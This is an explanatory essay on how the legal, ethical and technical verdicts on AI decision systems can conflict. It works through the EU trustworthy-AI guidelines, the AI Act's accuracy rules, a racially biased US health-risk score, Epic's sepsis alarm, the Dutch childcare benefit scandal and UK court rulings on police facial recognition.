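# When legal compliance, ethical acceptability and technical performance disagree about one AI system

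## What do the legal, ethical and technical verdicts on an AI system each measure?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people face at least three questions about any system: is it lawful, is it ethically acceptable, and does it work? Different people answer these questions at different times and from different evidence, so the answers can disagree. A police force can lose in court over a tool that its officers find useful. A city can review an algorithm carefully and then learn from a pilot that it does no better than the staff.

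A *legal verdict* is a finding on whether a particular party's use of a system complies with the law in force at that place and time. An *ethical verdict* is a reasoned judgment on whether using the system is acceptable, considering everyone it affects. A *technical verdict* is a finding on how well the system performs. Whoever gives it must specify whether "performs" means *accuracy*, which is how often the system's outputs match a reference answer, or *benefit in use*, which is how much real outcomes improve when people work with the system rather than without it.

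### The 2019 guidelines

An influential version of this three-way division comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent expert group wrote. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, where "robust" covers both technical soundness and the social setting in which the system runs.

The group that drafted the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI separated law from ethics late in the process. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the drafting from the inside, as Smuha was the group's coordinator at the Commission. The draft of December 2018 had only two components. One combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles, and the other was technical robustness. The draft received more than 500 comments, and many commenters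 objected that it confused ethics with law. At worst, they thought, it invited "ethics-washing", in which companies offer voluntary principles as a substitute for binding rules. A small legal task force then reviewed the text, and the group split the first component in two.

In the final version, each component is necessary but none is sufficient. The group reasoned that laws can lag behind technology or diverge from ethical norms, so compliance does not settle whether a system is acceptable, and that a system built with good intentions can still cause unintended harm. The group wrote that the three should ideally work in harmony and that, where they conflict, society "should endeavour to align them".

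That sentence states an aim but gives no rule for settling a conflict. It doesn't specify who in society should do the aligning, which component should give way in the meantime, or what a hospital should do with a system that helps its patients but breaks the law. The guidelines' section on trade-offs does say that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But as Smuha describes it, that section responds to commenters' request for help with tensions among ethical principles and requirements. It does not cover a clash between an ethical judgment and a legal one. The guidelines also do not explicitly deal with the lawful component. They treat legal compliance as a precondition and offer further advice.

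The components also overlap. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles. One requirement, "technical robustness and safety", includes accuracy, so an inaccurate system fails an ethical requirement as well as a technical one. The EU later passed the AI Act, its 2024 law regulating AI by level of risk. The Act's preamble lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles that do not affect the Act's own binding duties (*Recital 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

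### Who gives each verdict, and about what

Legal duties fall on parties, so a legal verdict is about somebody's conduct. One organisation can therefore break the law with the same software that another provides or uses lawfully. The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. It also distinguishes models from systems. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system is a model together with other components, such as a user interface, and that most of the Act's duties concern systems.

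Several bodies can give a legal verdict, and their verdicts carry different weight. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in education, law enforcement and public services, or in products like medical devices. The provider usually assesses its own compliance and keeps documents to prove it, but an outside body must assess certain systems. National authorities monitor the system once it is on the market, and a court may make the final ruling years later. A provider's own declaration is therefore better read as a claim still to be checked than as a verdict equal to a court's judgment.

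Passing the legal test means complying with the rules in force at the time, so the verdict can depend on the date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amendment postponing the Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products. A company that sells a stand-alone high-risk system in November 2027 therefore need not meet the Act's accuracy requirement, while one that first sells an identical system in January 2028 must. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, bind both companies throughout.

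Legal compliance does not establish that a system is harmless. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 82* page, a national authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must then require the responsible company to remove the risk, and the Commission reviews whether the measure was justified.

The ethical verdict may come from an ethics board, a researcher, or the staff who write an *impact assessment*, a documented study, usually made before use, of a system's likely effects on people and their rights. None of them has the standing of a court. They judge the use of the system in its setting: who bears the errors, who gains, and what would happen to the same people without it. Most reviewers give the verdict before launch, when the effects are still forecasts, and evidence from use can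 overturn it. There is no fixed pass mark, so the verdict depends on the quality of the reasons for it. Tools that turn the guidelines into an assessment, such as the expert group's own 2020 checklist, organise the questions, but reviewers must still answer them and will sometimes reasonably differ. All 52 experts signed the 2019 guidelines, but according to a statement on the first page, not every member agrees with every sentence.

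Technical verdicts come from developers, independent testers and researchers who run trials. An accuracy test usually evaluates the model alone, before launch, on stored data. A study of benefit evaluates the model together with the people who use it, so it can't be done until they are using it. Someone also has to choose the threshold for passing.

### Accuracy and benefit in use

Accuracy can be measured in several ways, which can give very different impressions of the same system. An invented example is a tool that examines photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A clinic tries it on 1,000 people, of whom 10 have melanoma. The tool flags 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 people without melanoma.

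- *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags: 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the tool rightly leaves alone: 891 out of 990, or 90%.
- *Positive predictive value*, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who really have the condition: 8 out of 107, or about 7.5%.

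The tool classifies 899 of 1,000 people correctly, so its overall accuracy is 89.9%. A program that never flagged anybody would classify 990 correctly and score 99%, but it would find no cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open with a real claim of this type, a skin cancer app with "99.8% accuracy", and also object that a high score may mean very little when a disease is rare. The news headline they cite refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which suggests a different measure, the share of cleared people who are in fact healthy. The invented tool clears 893 people, 891 of them correctly, so it also scores 99.8% on that measure even though it misses one melanoma in five.

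Suppose a specialist clinic instead uses the tool on 1,000 patients whose doctors already suspect cancer, and 200 of them have melanoma. With the same software, sensitivity and specificity, the tool now flags 160 patients with melanoma and 80 without it, and its positive predictive value rises from 7.5% to 67%. So even a purely technical figure can depend on which patients the tool is used on, and not only on the model.

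These numbers don't measure whether the tool benefits patients. A correct flag helps someone only if that person sees a dermatologist, who then does something that would not have happened otherwise, early enough to matter. The 99 healthy people who are flagged get a fright and an unnecessary appointment. Only a comparison of outcomes with and without the tool can show whether the benefits outweigh these harms, and the result may disappoint, as it did with a system in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Conversely, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that a tool less accurate than the existing procedure may still be good enough to sort a queue so that the patients most likely to have cancer are seen first.

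### Value judgments inside a measure of accuracy

The AI Act's accuracy requirement shows that the technical, ethical and legal verdicts on a system do not separate neatly into facts, values and rules. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page gives no number and prescribes no measure, though providers must state in the instructions for use which measures they chose and what levels the system reached. In its request for technical standards, the Commission explained accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, which is broader than the share of right answers.

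Somebody therefore has to decide what to measure and how much is enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide this decision into four choices and argue that each involves judging which errors and risks are tolerable.

The first choice is which measure to use. Overall accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, which hardly anyone believes. One remedy is to give each false alarm a penalty of 1 and each missed melanoma a penalty of U. Suppose the makers of the invented tool can also offer a more cautious version, which misses 1 melanoma instead of 2 but raises 300 false alarms instead of 99. The total penalty is 2U + 99 for the original version and U + 300 for the cautious one, so the cautious version is better only if one missed melanoma is worse than 201 false alarms. Testing the tool on more photographs cannot determine U. Some philosophers would reject this weighting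 altogether, because it assumes that a death and a wasted appointment can be measured on one scale.

Developers must also decide how to balance several measures. They often combine sensitivity and positive predictive value into one figure, the F-score, which has a parameter for favouring one over the other. The parameter's effect is not proportional, so an outsider who sees only the final score will struggle to work out which measure the developer prioritised. Reporting the measures separately is more transparent but still requires judgment, since the developer must then set a minimum for each.

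A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but still include too few Black women to show how the tool performs on them. Balancing every combination of sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis takes a very large dataset. With a smaller one, the developer decides which groups will have enough patients for reliable results.

The last question is whether the threshold should be the performance of an average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say this depends on the tool's job. A tool that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well.

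Frohnapfel and colleagues add a difficulty that remains even after all four choices. Developers can usually build many models that have about the same overall accuracy but decide individual cases differently, which is called predictive multiplicity. Another tool with 80% sensitivity might miss a different two of the ten patients. The choice between the tools matters greatly to those patients, but the overall score gives no reason to prefer either. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that this arbitrariness conflicts with the Act, because providers must document accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons" and not just for a whole dataset. No court has yet tested this reading.

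Values influence which facts are collected and how good is good enough, but once those choices are fixed, the result is a matter of fact, such as that the tool found 8 melanomas out of 10. The choices still make the three verdicts partly dependent on one another. If a provider picks a lenient threshold, passes its own test and then cites the test as proof of legal compliance, the technical and legal verdicts agree because both rest on the same judgment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Technical standards may not help much here. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard on accuracy, still in draft when they wrote, to regulate procedure and leave the hard choices to providers and, ultimately, the authorities.

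### Eight combinations

If each verdict is either a pass or a fail, there are eight possible combinations. The cases in the following sections come mainly from the three starred rows. The technical column refers to benefit in use if someone has measured it, and to accuracy otherwise.

| Legal | Ethical | Technical | What the combination looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | A lawful, acceptable system that works |
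| Pass | Pass | Fail | ★ A carefully reviewed system that brings no benefit |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | ★ A lawful system that does its set task well and harms people |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | A system that harms people and does not work, though no law forbids it |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | ★ A useful and acceptable system whose use breaks the law |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | A well-meant system that breaks the law and does not help |
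| Fail | Fail | Pass | An effective system that is both unlawful and unacceptable |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | A system with nothing in its favour |

The table simplifies the cases. An ethical verdict can be conditional, such as "acceptable for now, with these safeguards". A system that passes on accuracy may fail to show a benefit in a trial, which would move it to another row. A new law can also move a system to another row without any change to the software. The table has no column for verdicts that nobody has reached, and the absence of a trial or a court case can easily be mistaken for a pass.

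## How can a lawful AI system do harm?

An AI system may count as lawful because a court has upheld it or only because nobody has challenged it, and in either case it can still hurt people. This can happen when no rule requires the check that would reveal the harm, when a product reaches patients without the review that similar products go through, or when officials and judges read the law in a way that makes the harmful outcome compulsory. The cases below are a health-risk score and a hospital alarm in the United States, and a benefits scandal in the Netherlands.

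### A check that no rule required

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use software to find the patients who need them most. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had the software's inputs and scores, together with records of the patients' later health and spending, a combination outsiders rarely get.

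The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the cutoff for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

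This happened because the makers trained the software to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. That is true on average, but the health system spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White one to get the same score, even though the software did not use race as an input.

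The product predicted its target, cost, accurately. A score is *calibrated* across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome regardless of group. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The equation roughly holds when Y is cost, but not when Y is the number of chronic conditions. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A tester who checked only cost would have passed the product, and cost was the usual measure. The Society of Actuaries had used it to measure accuracy when it compared ten leading products, including this one.

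Obermeyer and colleagues first ran a simulation to see how many places were at stake. They swapped healthier White patients above the top-3% line with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps depend on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, so the 46.5% measures the size of the gap and does not predict what a better product would achieve.

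In a more practical experiment, the researchers built three models in the same way, except that each predicted a different target. They tested the models on patients whose records they had held back from training.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
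| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The 14.1% comes from the researchers' own cost model and a smaller group of patients, so it isn't directly comparable with the commercial product's 17.7%. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group but made the model worse at finding expensive patients.

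That loss matters if the programme exists to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that aim. But they point out that such programmes don't reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden deterioration, and they increase spending on things like primary care. A model that predicts illness, or avoidable emergencies, is better suited to preventing deterioration.

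The doctors in the process corrected little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each score band would have made the share 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have made it 26.9%.

The study shows who missed the offer of help, but not how much missing it harmed their health. The finding holds beyond one hospital, since the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationally and got the same result. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined health and cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

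When the study appeared, no court or regulator had ruled on whether this product was lawful. Hospitals could use it because no federal rule specifically required them to compare how ill Black and White patients were at the same score. Complaints were unlikely to make up for the missing rule, since patients can't object to being left out of a programme they have never heard of.

### An alarm sold without review

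Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but the FDA did not publish final guidance on the limits of the exemption until 2022. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for sepsis in April 2024, and that tool came from Prenosis, not Epic. By then hospitals had been using Epic's model for about six years without FDA review. The public record shows no ruling that the model was exempt, so it too counted as lawful only because no one had found that it broke the law.

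In 2021, three years after the release, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's *area under the curve* was 0.63. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported substantially better performance.

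At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The model could have added to ordinary care in 183 sepsis cases (7%), where it flagged patients to whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference between Epic's accuracy figures and the researchers' to how each side defined sepsis and its onset. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had relied on billing codes, which Singh considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so some alerts would have come after a doctor had begun to suspect an infection.

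The study documents indirect harm, though it did not measure whether patients died because of missed alerts. Hospitals relied on an alarm that missed most cases, and staff had to respond to thousands of false alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

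Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on it, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures, while the old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. The team found no major differences in its performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

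But many of the alerts are still false. When the researchers set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even those figures are generous, because the model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes and gets credit if any score during the stay crosses the threshold before sepsis begins. A nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether the patient will become septic soon. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares the same two ways of counting and reports an area under the curve of 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction.

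The 2026 study does not establish a benefit in use either, because it was not designed to measure deaths. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan results.

### A law that demanded the harm

The Dutch childcare benefit covers much of a family's childcare bill. The tax authority pays it in advance, and the parents pay the rest. For years, parents who could not show that they had paid their full share had to return the whole benefit.

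In an example from the Staatscourant (2019), the Dutch official gazette, a childcare centre charges €10,000 for the year. The parent receives €9,000 in benefit and should add €1,000, but pays the centre only €9,500 in total. Under the old approach, the parent would have to repay the tax authority all €9,000 because of the €500 shortfall. Under the approach that replaced it in 2019, the authority calculates the benefit on the €9,500 paid. The parent is entitled to 90% of that, or €8,550, and returns €450.

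Software affected an earlier step, the choice of which families to investigate. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that gave benefit applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Investigators also found many families without the model, by pursuing suspicions about particular childcare agencies. The repayment rule then determined how much a mistake would cost a family. Under a milder rule, a false alarm might have meant an afternoon of paperwork, but under this one a single missing payment could leave a family owing a full year's benefit. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, some with debts they had no prospect of repaying.

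Unlike the two American products, the repayment rule had a court's explicit approval. The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak, the part of the Council of State that hears final appeals in benefit cases, later reviewed its own rulings and acknowledged that it had accepted this "all-or-nothing" approach from 2011 to October 2019. Human rights arguments did not help parents either. In July 2018, the court held that recovering the benefit from a mother of two did not interfere with her right to family life (Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019).

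In 2017 the court ruled against the tax authority for stopping a family's benefit before officials had finished investigating, as the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But the ruling concerned procedure and did not change the repayment rule.

On 23 October 2019 the court reversed its position in two rulings. In one, it accepted that a parent who had paid part of the costs could be entitled to part of the benefit. In the other, which Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) analyse, it required the tax authority to weigh the parent's interests before demanding money back. The judges explained that the many cases over the years had shown them how serious the financial consequences were. Parliament had not changed the law. The government noted in a letter to the Tweede Kamer that, according to the court, the existing law already left room for a proportional calculation.

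These rulings were about repayment and did not establish that the tax authority had been entitled to select families or use their data as it did. The Dutch data protection authority investigated those questions separately and reported in July 2020 that the tax authority had broken the law in three ways. It had kept records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities without needing them, used nationality as an indicator in the risk model, and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. The regulator called the processing discriminatory as well as unlawful and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

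The affair is therefore only partly an example of lawful harm. The highest court had upheld full repayment, so a tax official who demanded €9,000 in 2015 was following the law as the court then interpreted it. But nobody with authority had approved the use of nationality in the risk model, and a regulator later found that use illegal.

### US rules in late 2026

Since the Obermeyer study, the US government has introduced a rule to address such problems and then weakened the law around it. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and simpler aids. Organisations that use these tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

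Besides a general ban on discriminating through these tools, § 92.210 requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The product that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital would have had to examine it only because it happened to use age and sex. A version without any demographic inputs would have escaped that duty while producing much the same racial gap.

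The provision is still in force. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that dealt with gender identity, but § 92.210 is not on the list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced on 1 June 2026 that the regulation's core protections remained in effect.

Changes to the regulations under a different law have made the provision's reach less certain. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, federal regulations under Title VI also covered *disparate impact*, where a practice unintentionally disadvantages one group more than others. The Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its own regulations in December 2025, and HHS announced on 23 July 2026 that it was doing the same. According to LeadingAge's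 *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, HHS did not invite public comment, and its change took effect immediately.

The health-risk score is a clear example of disparate impact. Its makers excluded race and meant to predict cost, but Black patients still lost places. HHS has dropped disparate-impact liability under Title VI. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether an unintended gap still counts as the "discrimination" that § 92.210 requires hospitals to try to reduce. Hospitals must still make that effort, but a regulator may find it harder to penalise one that does so and leaves the gap in place.

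For the sepsis alarm, the relevant document is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Under the 2016 law, software for health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
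- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision with recommendations.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a medical device. In the FDA's view, such software produces a specific diagnosis or instruction, and in an emergency nobody has time to check how it reached that result. The guidance is not binding and names no products, but a company that sells a sepsis alarm today can hardly claim not to know the FDA's position.

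Elsewhere the FDA has loosened its approach. Software that gave a doctor only one recommendation was previously likely to count as a device. The agency now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is medically appropriate and the other criteria are met. This can help a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not one that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), does not regard the revision as a fundamental shift. Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* that the FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI in patient care and published a discussion paper in August.

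HHS certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. In October 2026, it removed 14 of the certification criteria and revised seven others, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026).

### The case for and against stricter rules

The most concrete argument against stricter rules is their cost. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that HHS expects the October certification changes alone to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the agency had added conditions Congress never wrote and so discouraged useful products. When the FDA revised the guidance in January, its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation"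 (quoted in Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*).

Regulatory delay can also lead to deaths, at least in principle. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. If an alarm leads to faster treatment, patients it could have saved will die while a regulator spends a year reviewing it. Reviews could also slow improvements. Epic's second version is better than its first by every measure the 2026 study used, and a requirement to review each revision might have kept hospitals on the worse model for longer. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes the alarm leads to faster treatment. Nobody can say how many deaths a delay causes until someone has measured whether the alarm saves lives, and a company that can sell its product without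 evidence has less reason to pay for that study.

AI tools still need to be checked, however, when developers no longer have to do it. Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that lighter rules reduce developers' costs but force hospitals to vet AI themselves. A large university hospital may manage that, but Wong and colleagues note in their 2026 study that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. If hundreds of hospitals must each repeat a test or skip it, the health system as a whole saves less than developers do.

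A similar argument concerns discrimination. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* defends disparate-impact rules because they let people challenge barriers that look neutral but cause harm in practice. Supporters of the repeal reply that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and the Department of Justice said it repealed the rules to follow the statute more closely. That argument is about what Congress enacted. It doesn't show that unintended disparities are harmless, and in the health-risk case they clearly did harm.

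The American cases support some stricter rules more than others. An FDA-style review before sale might have stopped the first sepsis model, but it could not have guaranteed the second one's performance in a particular hospital. One of the four health systems in the 2026 study needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and another needed 37. A hospital can only find the right threshold by testing the model on its own patients. The health-risk score might even have passed a review before sale, because reviewers who used the industry's standard measure would have checked how well it predicted cost.

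Mandatory testing of tools in use would have been more likely to find both problems, and it need not be expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues worked largely from records the hospital already held, and the manufacturer could keep the tool's inputs and training process and change only the target. The researchers did need access to the scores and the patients' outcomes, which most outsiders lack. Small hospitals would still need help with the analysis, which is a reason to make developers share the work.

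None of this would have protected the Dutch parents from the repayment rule. A test of the risk model could have exposed the use of nationality and spared some families an investigation. But a fairly selected parent who was €500 short would still have owed €9,000 until the judges changed their reading of the law.

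## How can a useful AI system be unlawful?

An organisation can break the law with a system that does its job well, because the law also governs how the organisation obtains its data, how much freedom it gives its staff and what it checks before using the system. Courts in Britain have ruled on two police forces' use of live facial recognition. South Wales Police lost in 2020, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) won in 2026. The forces differed mainly in their written rules about when officers could use it and against whom.

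### Proportionate but unlawful in South Wales

The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes the South Wales system. Officers mounted cameras on a van or a pole in a public place. Software measured each passing face and compared the measurements with those of the faces on a *watchlist*, a set of photographs the police had chosen for that day. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether to send colleagues to speak to the person. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more wanted people. The software immediately deleted the measurements of everyone who didn't match, though the force kept the ordinary video for 31 days.

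South Wales Police used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Nearly all belonged to people the police had no interest in.

One of those people was Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who said he had twice come within range of the cameras in Cardiff. On the first occasion, in a shopping street in December 2017, the force was using three watchlists with 919 entries. Over eight hours the system produced ten possible matches, of which eight were correct, giving a positive predictive value of 80%. The police made two arrests. The system's sensitivity is unknown, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlists walked past without setting off an alert. On the second occasion, at a defence exhibition three months later, the system made one correct match and no false ones, and the police arrested nobody.

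A lower court dismissed Bridges's claim in September 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously accepted three of them.

Bridges's first argument concerned Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law", which means that clear, published rules must limit what officials can do. The judges found that the South Wales rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One document let the police include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anybody who interested them, and no document gave criteria for choosing a location.

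The judges accepted that a force's own published policies can count as law for this purpose, so an Act of Parliament was not required. But they rejected the force's comparison with ordinary photographs and CCTV. Facial recognition needed tighter rules because it was new and automatic, and it processed sensitive data about large numbers of people who were not suspected of anything.

Bridges lost on his second ground, *proportionality*, which is a separate condition under Article 8. The court weighed the system's actual and expected benefits, which it considered potentially great, against the effect on Bridges, which it considered minor, and concluded that the use was proportionate. This is consistent with the finding of illegality, because a police force may have a good enough reason to scan faces in a particular street and still lack rules that would stop it from scanning faces elsewhere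 without a good reason.

The weighing was also too narrow for an ethical verdict, because it compared the benefit to the whole public with the burden on only one man. Someone judging the system's ethics would have to consider everyone else in the crowd, including anyone officers stopped by mistake.

The third ground was about the impact assessment that data protection law requires. South Wales Police had written one, but the judges found it deficient because its writers had assumed that the system did not infringe Article 8, when infringement was the main effect they were supposed to examine.

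On the fourth ground, the court declined to decide whether the force had an adequate policy document for handling sensitive data. The duty to have one came from a 2018 Act, and Bridges had complained about two deployments that took place before the Act was in force.

Bridges's last successful ground was the *public sector equality duty*, which requires public authorities to consider whether their policies might have a discriminatory effect. He argued that the force had never considered whether the software produced more matches for women and for people from ethnic minorities. The lower court had excused this because nothing suggested such a problem when the trial began in April 2017. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the force should have taken reasonable steps to find out. The force had therefore broken the law by not investigating, although the judges said there was no clear evidence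 that the software was biased.

The court issued a declaration, a formal statement of the points on which Bridges had won, and South Wales Police did not appeal. The force could correct all three defects without changing the software, and none of them was a failure to recognise faces.

### A lawful policy in London

In February 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist photograph of his brother. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, officers held Thompson for more than 20 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints, checked him for scars and tattoos, and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. The software's mistake was understandable, as brothers often look alike, but the officers had evidence of the mistake and did not act on it.

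Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, began a legal challenge that May. The Met then reviewed its policy and adopted a new one in September. The new version removed some broad categories from the watchlists, such as victims of crime and associates of other people on a list.

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, decided by the High Court on 21 April 2026, concerned only this new policy. The claimants argued that it still left officers too free to choose where, why and against whom to use the cameras, the same defect that had led to the ruling against South Wales Police. The court disagreed and dismissed the claim.

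The Met's policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, at protective security operations such as those for major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be in a particular place. It lists who may go on a watchlist and requires senior officers to authorise each deployment. They must also assess whether the deployment is proportionate and whether it might deter people from protesting.

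William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, explains on the legal blog Inforrm that the Met identifies crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each one from three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate is in the top 25% for its police district. The Met also relies on "operational experience", a phrase the claimants considered too vague. The judges took it to mean the force's collective knowledge rather than an individual officer's hunch.

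This rule is much clearer than anything South Wales Police had in 2017, but it can still be broad. The threshold is relative to other hexagons in the same district, so roughly a quarter of the hexagons will qualify whether the district is quiet or violent. Big Brother Watch maintains that the policy allows the police to use the cameras across most of London.

### What the High Court did not decide

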